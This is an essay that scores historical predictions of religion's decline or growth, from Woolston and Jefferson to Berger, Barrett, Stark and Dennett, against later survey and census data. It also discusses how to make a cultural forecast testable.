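# How Well Predictions of Religion's Decline Held Up, and What They Teach About Forecasting Cultural Change

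## What the secularization thesis says and how a prediction can be scored

The secularization thesis holds that modernization (the joint growth of industry, cities, schooling, science and wealth) reduces the social power of religion, the religiousness of individuals, or both. The idea is about three centuries old, and scholars of religion generally accepted it from roughly 1960 to 1985, according to Stolz (2020) in *Secularization theories in the twenty-first century*. In 1968 the sociologist Peter Berger told the *New York Times* that by the twenty-first century believers would probably survive only in small sects, "huddled together to resist a worldwide secular culture". Most forecasters of religion's decline gave neither a date nor a place, and many left it unclear what exactly would decline. Rodney Stark, a fierce critic of the thesis, quotes Berger's forecast in *Secularization, R.I.P*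 as an exception. Berger later withdrew the forecast, but anyone could check it because it named a date and a place.

### How modern life might weaken religion

Proponents have named science most often as the cause of religion's decline. Auguste Comte, the nineteenth-century French philosopher who gave sociology its name, held that humanity was outgrowing a "theological stage" and that the new science of society would replace religion as the basis of moral judgment. Max Weber gave a subtler account in a 1917 lecture, available in English as *The Disenchantment of Modern Life*. He argued that modern people are confident they could find out how the things around them work if they wished. They believe they can in principle "master all things by calculation", and so have no need to plead with spirits. Weber called this change disenchantment. He denied that modern people actually know more about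 the conditions they live under, since the ordinary streetcar passenger has no idea what makes it move. Which account is right matters for testing, because Comte's implies that religion should weaken first among people who learn science, while under Weber's it could weaken even among people who have learned none, as long as they trust that engineers understand the machines they use.

Émile Durkheim, Weber's French contemporary, emphasized specialized institutions. He argued that religion had once run through all of social life, and that politics, economic life and science then broke away from it. According to the sociological survey in Encyclopedia.com's *Secularization*, Durkheim thought science would displace religious beliefs but that people would go on treating society itself as sacred.

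The British sociologist Bryan Wilson built a fuller theory on the same process, which sociologists call differentiation. His 1987 encyclopedia article defines secularization as the process by which religious institutions, activities and ways of thinking lose social significance. In his account, specialists who need no theological training take over schools, hospitals and courts. People who spend their days inside such institutions get used to reasoning about cause and effect, and people who move to the city leave the settled communities where religion was rooted. Crosses and rosaries become ornaments. On this view, religion can lose social significance without anyone reading philosophy or deciding that God does not exist.

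Berger argued in *The Sacred Canopy* (1967) that pluralism weakens religious belief. People easily hold a belief that everyone around them shares, but when their neighbours hold several different faiths, each faith becomes one option among others and people become less certain of their own. Stark and other sociologists who treat religion as a market argued the opposite, that a church with a monopoly makes little effort and competition for members raises the general level of religiousness. Pollack, in *Toward a New Paradigm for the Sociology of Religion?*, suggests that both could be right in different places. Competition may increase enthusiasm where nearly everyone takes some religion for granted, as in the United States, but in the Netherlands or Great Britain, where fewer people do, the same variety may only make every faith look optional. Pollack's hypothesis makes the predicted effect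 of pluralism depend on how religious a country already is.

Wealth became a prominent explanation later, with *Sacred and Secular* (2004) by the political scientists Pippa Norris and Ronald Inglehart. As Stolz summarizes it, they regard religion as a way of coping with risk. Where children often die young, illness goes untreated and politics is violent, people may have little else to turn to. Richer countries have fewer such dangers and more secular ways of handling those that remain. The resulting sense that one can take survival for granted is called existential security, and religion should weaken as it grows. Unlike Comte's scheme of stages, this account allows for a reversal, because a long collapse in living standards ought to make people more religious again.

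Pollack (2015) argues in *Varieties of Secularization Theories and Their Indispensable Core* that proponents of secularization theory share only two claims, that religion matters less in modern societies than in earlier ones and that modernization is the main reason. In Pollack's reading, they do not predict that religion will disappear. That prediction came from Comte, from a 1960s textbook by the anthropologist Anthony Wallace and from few others, and Norris and Inglehart describe their own argument as "probabilistic, not deterministic". Stark instead describes proponents who applied the doctrine to the whole world and thought secularization was irreversible. Both can cite texts, but Pollack's description fits today's theorists better, while Stark's fits many of the people who made bold public predictions. Norris and Inglehart should therefore not be marked down for what Wallace wrote.

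### Three claims under one name

Casanova (2013), in *Is Secularization Global?*, separates three things that scholars call secularization:

- Science, the state and the market come to operate independently of religious norms and institutions.
- Religion retreats from public life and becomes a private matter.
- Individuals believe and practise less.

Casanova judges that the independence of institutions is global, while the decline of belief and practice is common in Western Europe but not worldwide. Casanova (2010) proposes testing each of the three developments as a separate claim that could turn out false, because they were historically entangled in Europe and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for all. They do not always occur together. Wilson noted in 1987 that church membership was significantly higher in the United States, which has no established church, than in England,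 which has one.

Even the classic theorists disagreed about whether one change causes another. Berger thought that as society secularizes, so does "consciousness", meaning more people interpret their own lives without religion. Thomas Luckmann agreed with Berger about institutions but denied this. According to Pollack, Luckmann held that churches can lose their public standing while individuals stay religious.

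The dispute became bitter when critics began to produce survey data. In his *Secularization* entry in the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society, the Belgian sociologist Karel Dobbelaere maintains that secularization happens to societies, and that the religiousness of individuals "is not a valid indicator" of it. He reasons that too many other influences act on individuals for their churchgoing to be a reliable measure of change in the social system, so on his view high attendance in America is not a counterexample.

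Stark calls this a "breathtaking recent evasion". He writes that if the thesis were only about the political power of European bishops, there would be nothing to argue about, since everyone agrees that they have lost it. But the people who predicted religion's decline were writing about personal faith. Thomas Jefferson expected young Americans to die as Unitarians, a forecast about belief, and Friedrich Engels worried about the religious "fantasies" of the masses, not their bishops. Stark adds that Dobbelaere, speaking at a conference in Rome with Liliane Voyé, said that science promotes atheism and that this explains a long-term decline in religious practice.

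An older text, Dobbelaere (1979), partly supports the charge. It defined secularization as a loss of reference to the supernatural "on the level of consciousness", though the same passage links that loss to the growing independence of institutions. Stark therefore has the better case on the history. But Dobbelaere is right that the authority of churches and the piety of individuals are different things and may change for different reasons, so it makes sense to judge each forecaster on the claim they made. Claims about institutions can also be tested. Wilson listed measures for them, including the share of national product that goes to religion, the number of churches and clergy relative to population, and the pay of clergy relative to other professions.

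### Participation, importance and belonging

Survey researchers commonly measure individual religiosity by participation (attending worship), importance (saying that religion matters in one's life) and belonging (identifying with a religion). *The three stages of religious decline around the world* (Stolz, de Graaf and colleagues, 2025) compares 111 countries and territories on all three. It separately counts people who attend weekly, people who call religion very important and people who name any religion as their own. It uses a different measure of participation for East Asia, where temple worship does not follow a weekly schedule.

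In Denmark the three measures differ widely. Hackett (2025) reports in *How religion declines around the world* that 79% of Danes aged 40 and over belong to a religion. Among Danes under 40 the figure is 26 points lower, or about 53%. Yet few Danes of any age attend services regularly or consider religion important in their lives. A researcher who looked only at attendance would therefore find a thoroughly secular country with little difference between old and young, while one who looked only at belonging would find a mostly religious country in steep decline.

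None of the three measures captures belief directly. People who report no religion (the religiously unaffiliated, or "nones") may still believe in God or in spirits, and many Europeans who believe in God rarely attend church. Stark thinks it absurd to call a country highly secularized when most of its inhabitants believe in God, but someone who defines secularization by attendance would not.

### Cohort replacement and period effects

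A country's average religiosity can fall in two ways. In cohort replacement, older generations die and less religious ones take their place, so the average can fall even if no individual becomes less religious. In a period effect, something, perhaps a war or a revolution, makes people of all ages less religious at about the same time.

Suppose a country has three adult generations of equal size. In the first survey, 60% of the old, 40% of the middle-aged and 20% of the young attend worship weekly, so the national figure is 40%. Twenty-five years later, the old have died, everyone else has moved up one age group without changing their habits, and 15% of the new young generation attend. Suppose instead that, from the same starting point, a scandal cuts attendance by 15 percentage points in every generation within five years.

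| Age group | First survey | 25 years later, after cohort replacement | 5 years later, after a period effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 60% | 40% | 45% |
| Middle-aged | 40% | 20% | 25% |
| Young | 20% | 15% | 5% |
| All adults | 40% | 25% | 25% |

National attendance ends at 25% in both cases, so a researcher has to follow people born in the same years to tell the cases apart. Among those who were middle-aged at the first survey, 40% still attend under cohort replacement, compared with 25% after the scandal.

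The two also call for different forecasts. People may forget a scandal, and attendance may climb back to 40%. With cohort replacement, even if the next generation of young adults also attends at 15%, the national figure will fall to about 17% over the following 25 years, because the older people who die attended more than the young adults who replace them. Stolz concludes from two decades of research that religious decline in Western countries has come mainly from cohort replacement. David Voas's model of a "secular transition", in which each country passes through a similar decline lasting about 200 years, also depends on cohort replacement.

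A gap between young and old in a single survey does not prove that cohort replacement is under way. Young people may attend services less because of their age, and return when they have children. Stolz and colleagues mainly compare adults under 40 with older adults, and they advise caution about reading the difference as change over time.

### Direction, size, timing and scope

A scoreable prediction includes a measure, a place, a date and a size, so that it can turn out wrong. An invented example is that fewer than 40% of Danes under 40 will identify with a religion by 2040, down from about 53%. Such a forecast can receive four separate scores.

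A prediction gets the *direction* right if the measure moved the predicted way. This is the easiest test to pass, especially where a trend has already run for decades, so a forecaster deserves credit only for beating a baseline forecast, meaning a simple rule such as "no change" or "the trend continues".

*Size* compares the predicted change with the actual one. If the Danish figure came out at 48%, the forecaster would be right about the direction, but the fall would be less than half of what was predicted. Scoring size also requires a reliable starting level, which may not exist for the distant past. Stark collects complaints by medieval clergy that hardly anyone came to church, and argues that participation in northern and western Europe was low centuries before modernization began. Wilson replies that many of these complaints concerned paganism and heresy, which are signs of a religious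 society. They disagree partly because Stark has attendance in mind and Wilson the place of the supernatural in daily life. Either way, counts from around the time of the forecast are a safer baseline than a supposed age of faith.

*Timing* is whether the change arrived by the stated date, and *geographical scope* is whether it happened everywhere the forecaster said it would. A forecast about Denmark gets no credit for change in Sweden, and a worldwide forecast cannot succeed if the change happened only in Denmark.

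The bare claim that "religion will fade" is too vague on these four points to be proved wrong. It gives a direction but names no measure, so its defender can point to whichever one is falling: attendance if belief holds steady, or the influence of bishops if attendance holds too. It gives no size, so a drop of one percentage point would count. It also gives no date. Stark observes that Engels would say only "soon", and that later writers replaced "soon" with "under way" or "ongoing". Wallace allowed several hundred years. Stark puts Weber in the "soon" group as well, which seems a little unfair, because Weber's lecture describes a process already thousands of years old and sets no date for its end. Finally, the claim doesn't specify its scope, so the defender can count secular countries as confirmation and say that religious ones have not modernized enough yet.

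Predictions that religion will survive can be just as vague. "Religion will always be with us" also has no measure, size or date, and a handful of believers anywhere would be enough to confirm it. If the huddled sects Berger predicted had come about, people who said religion would fade and people who said it would survive could both have claimed to be right.

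## Dated predictions of religion's decline or return, checked against the outcome

Thomas Woolston, an English clergyman turned freethinker, seems to have been the first person to predict a date for the end of Christianity. According to Stark, Woolston wrote in about 1710 that Christianity would not last another two centuries. *Religion Is Here to Stay* (Bishop, 2020) gives his date as 1900. Forecasters have set new dates ever since, and from about 1970 some scholars made equally definite predictions that religion would grow.

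The predictions came from very different settings. Jefferson wrote privately to a friend in 1822, in *To Dr. Benjamin Waterhouse*. Berger was talking to a newspaper. Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, two American futurists, published a long list of trends in *The Year 2000* (1967). David Barrett, an Anglican missionary in Kenya, compiled church statistics. The British sociologist Steve Bruce and Fenggang Yang, an American sociologist who studies religion in China, each extended a membership curve. The philosopher Daniel Dennett wrote *The Evaporation of the Powerful Mystique of Religion* (2007) in response to a website's annual question, "What are you optimistic about?"

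In the table, a forecast counts as right on size if the actual figure was within about a fifth of the predicted one. A dash means the forecaster made no prediction on that point.

| Forecaster | Prediction | Deadline | Outcome | Direction | Size | Timing | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woolston, about 1710 (second-hand) | Christianity will be gone | 1900 | About a third of the world was Christian in 1900 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
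| Voltaire, 1767 (doubtful attribution) | Christianity will end within fifty years | About 1817 | The churches outlived the French Revolution, though weakened in France | Partly right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Frederick the Great, 1767 | France and Austria will close monasteries and take their wealth | – | Austria began in the 1780s, France in 1789 | Right | Partly right | – | Right |
| Jefferson, 1822 | Every young man in the United States will die a Unitarian | About 1890 | Unitarians remained few; Baptists and Methodists multiplied | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
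| Comte, 1851 | He will preach positivism in Notre-Dame | Before 1860 | Comte died in 1857; the cathedral stayed Catholic | Wrong | – | Wrong | Wrong |
| Wallace, 1966 | Supernatural belief will die out all over the world | Several hundred years | Open | Mixed so far | Open | Open | Open |
| Kahn and Wiener, 1967 | Cultures will grow more secular and this-worldly | 2000 | True of Western Europe; religion revived in much of the Muslim and ex-communist world | Partly right | – | Partly right | Wrong |
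| Berger, 1968 | Believers will probably survive only in small sects | 2000 | About 13% of the world did not believe | Right in Western Europe | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Barrett, 1970 | Africa will have 350 million Christians | 2000 | About 360 million | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Stark, 1984 | There will be 64 to 265 million Mormons | 2080 | About 17.5 million on church rolls in 2024 | Right so far | Open; growth has slowed | Open | Open |
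| Stark, 1999 | Religious commitment stays roughly stable in America and Europe | – | US church membership fell from 70% in 1999 to 47% in 2020 | Wrong | Wrong | – | Wrong |
| Bruce, early 2000s | British Methodism will cease to exist | About 2031 | Open; membership has more than halved | Right so far | Probably too large | Probably too early | Right so far |
| Dennett, 2007 | Religion will no longer command awe in most quarters | About 2032 | Open | Partly right so far | – | Open | Doubtful |
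| Yang, 2014 | China will have 160 million Protestants, then 247 million Christians | 2025 and 2030 | Surveys find a flat and far smaller share | Wrong so far | Wrong so far | First date missed | Wrong so far |

### The early predictions in their original words

Woolston's forecast is famous, but its date is uncertain, so the year 1900 doesn't deserve much weight. Stark cites Woolston's works but quotes nothing from them. *Lettres du roi de Prusse et de M. de Voltaire* contains a second-hand account. On 10 February 1767, Frederick the Great of Prussia told Voltaire that Woolston had calculated another two hundred years for "l'infâme" ("the infamous thing"), Voltaire's name for superstition and the church that enforced it. Two hundred years from 1710 is 1910. Counted from the late 1720s, when Woolston published his notorious pamphlets on miracles, it is nearly 1930. The forecast failed on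 any of these dates, since Christianity outlasted them all.

Frederick thought Woolston had been too cautious, because religion was already collapsing by itself. According to Stark, Voltaire replied that the end would come within fifty years. But Voltaire's next two letters to the king, dated 3 March and 5 April, contain no such estimate, and in the second he complains that the devout still have influence in France. On 5 January he had told Frederick that there would be religions as long as there were rogues and fools. He wanted the king to destroy superstition among people who think, and expressly excluded the "canaille" (rabble), whom he considered unworthy of enlightenment. He may have given the fifty-year figure in another of his thousands of letters, but in this exchange he comes closer to predicting that most people will always be religious.

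The best forecast in the correspondence, which lists of failed prophecies leave out, is Frederick's of 24 March 1767. He observed that people were most superstitious where there were most monasteries. He wrote that France and Austria were deep in debt, and that their governments would be tempted by rich abbeys and, after profiting from a few, would take the rest. This was partly a plan, and it had no date. But Joseph II of Austria began dissolving monasteries in the 1780s, and in November 1789 the French National Assembly took over the church's property to deal with the state's debts. Frederick was right about the motive in France but wrong about it in Austria, where Joseph put much of the money into parishes. Frederick had also written on 10 February that the Jesuits might well be expelled from Spain, and the Spanish crown expelled them within two months.

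Jefferson's sentence, unlike Voltaire's, is genuine. He wrote that the doctrine of one God was reviving in America, and "I trust that there is not a young man now living" in the country who would not die a Unitarian. "I trust" makes this sound more like a hope than a calculation. In the next paragraph he worries that Unitarians, once they had won, would ruin their success by writing creeds. Two and a half years later, in a letter to the same friend that Monticello has transcribed as *Extract from Thomas Jefferson to Benjamin Waterhouse*, he wrote that his neighbourhood was too thinly settled and too divided among other sects to support a preacher, so he would have to be "an Unitarian by myself". He still believed that many of his neighbours would convert if they could hear the question fairly stated.

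Jefferson's prediction failed badly. Cambridge Papers' *Secularisation* (2001) points out that the Second Great Awakening, a wave of Protestant revivals, was sweeping the country as he wrote, and that from the 1830s European atheists were predicting the end of his own deistic creed along with traditional Christianity. Stark counts him among the prophets of secularization because Unitarians hold a "minimalist conception of God", but this is odd, since a country full of Unitarians would still have been religious. Jefferson's letter lists a single perfect God, a future state of rewards and punishments, and love of God and neighbour as the doctrines of Jesus, and he expected Americans to adopt them. He was predicting the victory of one kind of Christianity over another.

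In a letter of 1851, Comte wrote that he was convinced he would be preaching positivism in Notre-Dame before 1860, as the only real and complete religion. Stark writes that Comte did not say when sociology would replace religion, but this letter does give a date. By the time he wrote it, Comte had designed a Religion of Humanity with its own priesthood, sacraments and calendar of saints. His one forecast that can be checked was therefore that a new religion would take over the buildings of an old one, and it failed on every point it specified.

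### Three forecasts from the 1960s

Wallace's textbook told American undergraduates that "the evolutionary future of religion is extinction", and that belief in supernatural powers was "doomed to die out, all over the world". Few forecasters have been so explicit about scope. Gottlieb (2011), in *Believe it or not*, doubts that any proponent of the secularization thesis ever believed religion would disappear entirely, but Wallace is a clear counterexample. He expected the process to take several hundred years, and only sixty have passed. Friedrich Nietzsche, as quoted by the Catholic Education Resource Center, thought the news of God's death would need "hundreds and hundreds" of years to reach everyone. Nobody now alive will be able to check either prediction over its full term.

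An interim check on Wallace's prediction is inconclusive. Gottlieb, using the World Religion Database, reports that atheists and agnostics rose from 0.2% of the world's population in 1900 to around 13% in 2000. No religion grew nearly as fast. But recorded unbelief peaked in the 1970s, not long after Wallace wrote, and then fell as communism collapsed. Some of the fall was a correction, since people under officially atheist governments had reason to hide their beliefs, and some was a real return to religion. In a rival forecast with a similarly distant deadline, Barrett and his colleague Todd Johnson expect more than 360 million followers of ethnic religions (polytheists, animists and shamanists) to remain in 2200.

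Kahn and Wiener put "increasingly sensate" cultures first in their list of long-term trends. They borrowed "sensate" from the sociologist Pitirim Sorokin and used it to mean empirical, this-worldly, secular, pragmatic and pleasure-seeking. With so many adjectives, some were likely to come true, and in Western Europe most did. In the United States the forecast did better than church attendance alone would suggest, because churchgoers themselves seem to have become more sensate. Gottlieb describes a study of an American city in the 1920s in which the most popular reason for going to church was that obedience to God required it. When researchers repeated the study in 1977, the most popular reason was "pleasure". By 2008 about 70% of religious Americans agreed that many religions can lead to eternal life.

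Kahn and Wiener got the scope wrong. They wrote about a trend of world civilization, but within twelve years of publication a revolution had put clerics in charge of Iran. They also didn't say how large the change would be, so their forecast could have meant anything from a slight change of mood to the emptying of Europe's churches. They deserve little credit for predicting the direction, which Western intellectuals had taken for granted since Comte.

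Berger's forecast from the following year, that only small sects of believers would be left by 2000, was bolder and easier to check. In the same *New York Times* interview, which *Not So Fast* (2013) quotes, he compared believers to a Tibetan astrologer on a long visit to an American university. For his forecast to come true, unbelief would have had to reach perhaps 90% or more, but it was about 13%. Religion did decline in Western Europe, but belief and belonging fell far less than he forecast. His forecast was closer for weekly worship.

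By 1974 Peter Berger was writing that he and others had overestimated how far secularization had gone and how irreversible it was. In 1998 he admitted to "one big mistake" in his career, according to The Christian Century's *Late scholar Peter Berger admitted 'big mistake' as sociologist of religion* (2017). He later described the error as taking the part for the whole, because he had applied to everyone a theory that suited Western Europe and an international class of intellectuals. In 2015 he claimed instead that most of the world was as religious as ever, which was also too sweeping, since many countries had become less religious by then.

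### Predictions of growth and of permanence

Barrett's forecast is the most successful of the fourteen. In a 1970 article in the *International Review of Mission*, he predicted that Africa would have 350 million Christians in 2000. The 2001 edition of the *World Christian Encyclopedia* put the number at about 360 million. Barrett edited the encyclopedia himself, which would normally make its figure suspect. But the Pew Research Center, working from censuses and surveys, counted a little over 500 million Christians in sub-Saharan Africa in 2010, which is hard to reconcile with a number much below 350 million ten years earlier.

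Barrett's forecast was better than a simple baseline, though not by a huge margin. Africa's population more than doubled between 1970 and 2000, to about 800 million. Roughly 40% of Africans were Christian in 1970, so someone who held that share constant and had a perfect population forecast would have predicted some 320 million Christians in 2000. Barrett also saw that conversion would add to the growth from births, though births accounted for most of the increase.

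Missionary observers were less accurate about the religions that Christianity was replacing. Gottlieb reports that in the early twentieth century people expected ethnic religions to give way to the first missionaries who targeted them, and to vanish within a generation. Their followers' share of the world's population did fall, but far more slowly than expected, from 7.3% in 1900 to 3.8% in 2000. Because the world's population nearly quadrupled over that period, the number of followers roughly doubled, from about 115 million to 230 million.

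In his 1984 article *The Rise of a New World Faith*, Stark projected the growth of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, which had about 4.6 million members in 1980. He calculated that it would have about 64 million in 2080 if it grew by 30% a decade, and about 265 million if it grew by 50%. Those figures can't be checked yet, but the same growth rates imply between about 13 million and 23 million members in 2020. The church reported 16.7 million, which is within that range.

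But the church's reported membership grew by only about 18% between 2010 and 2020, well below Stark's lower assumption. If it keeps growing at that rate, it will have about 45 million members in 2080, below Stark's projected range. The membership rolls also include many people who no longer consider themselves Mormons. In Brazil, the 2000 census counted about 200,000 Mormons, while the church claimed over 700,000. Stark was projecting the rolls, so it is fair to judge his projection by them, but a census, where one exists, is a better source for how many Mormons there are.

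Yang's forecast for China went wrong much faster. In 2014 he told the *Daily Telegraph* that the country's Protestants would grow from 58 million in 2010 to 160 million by 2025, which would require growth of about 7% a year. He also predicted that China would have 247 million Christians by 2030, including Catholics, more than any other country. In national surveys since 2010, the share of adults identifying as Christian has stayed at around 2%. Some Christians in unregistered churches surely hide their faith from interviewers, but an extraordinary number would have to do so for the 2025 figure to be right.

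Others did the same as Yang. In 2015, Berger repeated an estimate of over 100 million Chinese Christians. Gottlieb passed on a projection that unbelievers would fall from 11.6% of the world's population in 2010 to 7.6% in 2050, mainly because China was becoming more tolerant of religion. About two-thirds of the world's recorded unbelievers lived in China, so changes there would outweigh the secular trend in rich countries. The reasoning is sound, but nobody had a reliable count of religious people in China, and an error in the starting level carries through to every later year. The 2050 projection cannot be checked yet, but the Chinese government has tightened its control of religion since Gottlieb wrote, which has weakened the projection's main premise.

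Stark presented his 1999 critique of the secularization thesis as a description of the past. He found "no demonstrable long-term decline" in European religious participation, and said that American church membership had doubled since the 1830s while other signs of commitment had held steady or risen a little. But he also made an undated forecast when he said that his own market theory usually predicts "relatively stable levels of religious commitment". He thought either stability or growth would refute the secularization thesis.

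Stark's prediction failed quickly in the United States, where he was most confident. Gallup found that 70% of Americans belonged to a church, synagogue or mosque in 1999 and 47% in 2020. Stark had also attributed any rise in the number of Americans without a religion to changes in survey wording. That explanation was already out of date when he published it. The General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, had kept its wording, and the sociologists Michael Hout and Claude Fischer showed in 2002 that the share of its respondents with no religion had doubled during the 1990s, from 7% to 14%. In England, Stark relied on a report that the Church of England's decline had halted, but its average weekly attendance then fell from about 1.27 million in 2000 to about 850,000 in 2019.

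Stark's view of the longer past depends heavily on which years he compares. He notes that church membership in Britain was substantially higher in the late twentieth century than in 1800. That may well be true, but membership rose during the nineteenth century and fell during the twentieth, and comparing only the endpoints misses both changes. His critics could find a steep decline in the same records by starting in 1900. He was also rather quick to explain away modest declines. Laurence Iannaccone, an economist and an ally, had reconstructed attendance from surveys and found declines in East Germany, Slovenia and Great Britain that might fit the secularization thesis. Stark blamed the first two on communist rule and suggested that the third was already reversing.

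### Two deadlines still ahead

Bruce kept defending the secularization thesis after Berger had given it up, and wrote an article calling Berger's recantation unnecessary. Early in this century he extrapolated the decline in British Methodist membership and concluded that the denomination would cease to exist in about 2031. Membership has since fallen by more than half, from over 300,000 in 2001 to fewer than 150,000 by the early 2020s, so Bruce has the direction right.

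Bruce will probably still be wrong that Methodism will cease to exist by 2031. The church has been losing about 8,000 or 9,000 members a year, and at that pace membership would reach zero in the late 2030s. Even this may be too soon, because shrinking churches tend to lose a proportion of their members each year rather than a constant number. At 4% a year, nearly 100,000 Methodists would remain in 2031. The church could dissolve or merge before its last member dies, as organizations do when they can't maintain their buildings. A merger would make Bruce half right, which is a good reason to define "cease to exist" in advance.

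Dennett's prediction is less specific. He expected that in about 25 years almost all religions would have "evolved into very different phenomena", so that in most places religion would no longer command the awe it did in 2007. He compared this to smoking, which had gone from glamorous to merely permitted in fifty years. He expected information technology to cause the change, because parents and clergy could once control what children learned, but mobile phones, radio and the internet had made it impossible to keep out the facts that "gently, irresistibly undermine" fanaticism.

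Dennett hedged his prediction a good deal. He wrote that perhaps a majority of the world's people would still cling to their religion with a dangerous passion, and he left open whether the transformed institutions would count as religions, just as one can argue about whether dinosaurs are extinct or live on as birds. These two concessions make it hard to imagine a world in 2032 that would clearly refute him. He was more cautious still when he spoke to the Freedom From Religion Foundation in Chicago, offering five scenarios that included one in which religion sweeps the planet and another in which it is in its death throes (Dennett, 2008).

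With about six years left, the parts of Dennett's prediction that can be checked have a mixed record. He wrote that young people were quietly leaving the faith of their parents, and many more have since left in the United States and much of Europe. But he also claimed that the "not religious" were growing faster than Islam, whose growth was "bound to level off soon". Between 2010 and 2020, by Pew's count, the number of Muslims rose by 21% and the number of religiously unaffiliated people by 17%. Dennett expected to live to see the change he predicted, but he died in April 2024. Phones have spread to nearly every country, including many where religion has lost little of its standing, so in those places the mechanism he described works more slowly than he thought, if it works at all.

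### How critics chose the failures

Most of the early predictions are famous because Stark collected them to discredit secularization theory. He says he quotes Berger because Berger's words "so fully express the mood of the times", but he doesn't explain how he determined what that mood was. Suppose that in 1968, 190 of 200 scholars expected churchgoing to keep falling in Western Europe, and the other ten expected religion to vanish. A critic looking for failures would quote only the ten, so every prediction on the list would be wrong even though 95% of the scholars had been right.

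Other writers also copy predictions on the list from Stark. *Not So Fast*, a blog post on "the myth of religion's extinction", takes Berger's words from a later book by Stark, and Bishop relies on Stark for Woolston, Comte and others. A reader who finds Woolston in five places may therefore assume there are five independent sources, when all of them go back to Stark, whose account rests on a remark in a king's letter.

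Claims also become more definite when people repeat them. The anthropologist A. E. Crawley noted early in the twentieth century that "the opinion is everywhere gaining ground" that religion was a survival from primitive times. Stark presents this as Crawley's report of what other people thought, while Bishop's summary presents it as Crawley's own claim. Dennett's hedged forecast became more definite within days. The *Guardian* announced that he was looking forward to "the end of religion", or at least "the beginning of the end", in 2007, according to press clippings collected by Edge (2007), the website that had asked the question. Anyone who scores the *Guardian*'s sentence as Dennett's forecast will be judging him on something he didn't write.

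Stark's discussion of scientists shows that outcomes can be reported selectively too. In 1914 the American psychologist James Leuba asked a sample of scientists whether they believed in a God who answers prayer. About 42% did, more than he had hoped, and he predicted that disbelief would spread "parallel with the diffusion of knowledge". Edward Larson and Larry Witham repeated the survey in 1996 and found 39%. Stark reasonably presents this as a failed prediction, but his article leaves out their 1998 follow-up on elite scientists, a group Leuba had also surveyed. Belief had fallen from about 28% among Leuba's leading scientists to 7% among members of the National Academy of Sciences. The two elite groups are not strictly comparable, but sampling alone is unlikely to explain a fall of that size.

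He also includes a successful prediction of his own. In a conference paper written while the Soviet Union still existed, he argued that secular states "cannot root out religion" and might even strengthen it by trying. After the collapse of communism he quoted the passage and added, "And so it was." It was a good forecast, and few sociologists had made it. But we can't judge which school forecasts better from a collection of his opponents' worst predictions and his own best one.

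Predictions of extinction, such as the claim that Christianity would be gone by 1900, were wrong regardless of who found the quotations. But Stark's list can't show how often forecasts of decline fail in general, because it leaves out the dull ones. Stark even missed Comte's 1860 deadline, which would have supported his argument. Predictions of growth are also remembered selectively. People remember Barrett because he was right, and Yang because newspapers liked the idea of a Christian China. To calculate a fair success rate, someone would have to take, say, every article about the future of religion in a few journals between 1950 and 1980, extract the predictions before looking up the outcomes, and score them all.

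### Which predictions did best

Because the sample is so small and biased, comparing the kinds of prediction is safer than counting how many came true. Barrett forecast a single number for one continent thirty years ahead, and based it on births, which change slowly and which demographers already measured. Frederick forecast what governments would do, and could say why and how they would do it. Only these two got the size of a change even partly right. Frederick's forecast, which concerned church property rather than belief, may therefore be the most accurate claim about decline in the set.

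Predictions of "all" or "none" were the least accurate. Woolston predicted that there would be no Christians, Jefferson that every young man would become a Unitarian, and Berger that there would be hardly any believers outside small sects. Bruce had excellent data and was right that Methodism would decline, but he was probably wrong to predict that it would have no members left by 2031. A prediction that it would lose two-thirds of its members by then would have been close to correct.

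Forecasts that assumed a constant growth rate were nearly as unreliable. Stark's 30% a decade and Yang's 7% a year were plausible rates for a young movement, but both forecasters assumed the movement would keep growing that fast as it became large. Barrett also predicted fast growth, but most of it came from Africa's population growth, which was easier to predict because the parents of the next generation had already been born by 1970.

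Shorter horizons did not help forecasters much. Comte's prediction looked only nine years ahead and Yang's eleven, and both failed. Wishful thinking, Stark's preferred explanation for failed predictions, also does little to show who would be wrong. Woolston, Jefferson, Comte and Dennett wrongly predicted that their own side would win, but Barrett, a missionary, predicted the same for his side and was right. Berger, who called himself an incurable Lutheran, predicted that his side would lose and was as wrong as the first four.

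## What surveys and censuses show since the 1990s

Checking a worldwide forecast such as Wallace's requires figures that count religion in much the same way in nearly every country. The best set covers only one decade and measures only religious affiliation. It comes from Pew Research Center's *How the Global Religious Landscape Changed From 2010 to 2020*, published in 2025, which draws on more than 2,700 censuses, surveys and population registers from 201 countries and territories, home to 99.98% of the world's people.

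| Group | Share of world, 2010 | Share of world, 2020 | Change in number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christians | 30.6% | 28.8% | +122 million |
| Muslims | 23.8% | 25.6% | +347 million |
| Religiously unaffiliated | 23.3% | 24.2% | +270 million |
| Hindus | 14.9% | 14.9% | +126 million |
| Buddhists | 4.9% | 4.1% | −19 million |

The Muslim population grew fastest, almost entirely through births rather than conversion. A third of the world's Muslims were under 15 in 2020. The Muslim share of the population rose by five percentage points or more in only three countries (Kazakhstan, Benin and Lebanon). The religiously unaffiliated share rose by at least five points in 35 countries, including rises of 13 points in the United States and 17 in both Chile and Australia, but the unaffiliated share of the world's population rose by less than one point.

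### Births against departures

People without a religion are older on average than Christians, Muslims and Hindus, and have fewer children. Births and deaths alone would therefore have reduced their share of the world's population, but it rose because so many people, mostly Christians, left the religion they grew up in.

A hypothetical example shows how population growth and religious switching combine. In a group of 100 people, 77 are religious and 23 are unaffiliated, roughly the world's proportions in 2010. Over ten years, births minus deaths add 15% to the religious group and 5% to the unaffiliated, bringing them to about 89 and 24. If nobody switched, the unaffiliated share would fall from 23% to 21%. If three more people leave religion than join it, the share rises to 24% instead. A forecast based only on births and deaths would get the direction wrong, and one based only on switching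 would greatly overestimate the rise.

To estimate how many people had left religion, Pew Research Center compared the childhood and current religions of adults aged 18 to 54 in 117 countries and territories. For every person who had joined a religion after growing up without one, 3.2 had left religion altogether. This ratio is not adjusted for how many people were raised with and without a religion. If about three-quarters of these adults grew up with one, as the world totals suggest, the ratio would be about three to one even if people abandoned religious and non-religious upbringings at the same rate. Switching still reduces religion's share of the world population, because more people leave than join. Few Muslims or Hindus reported switching, though some people who have left Islam surely hide it in countries that punish apostasy.

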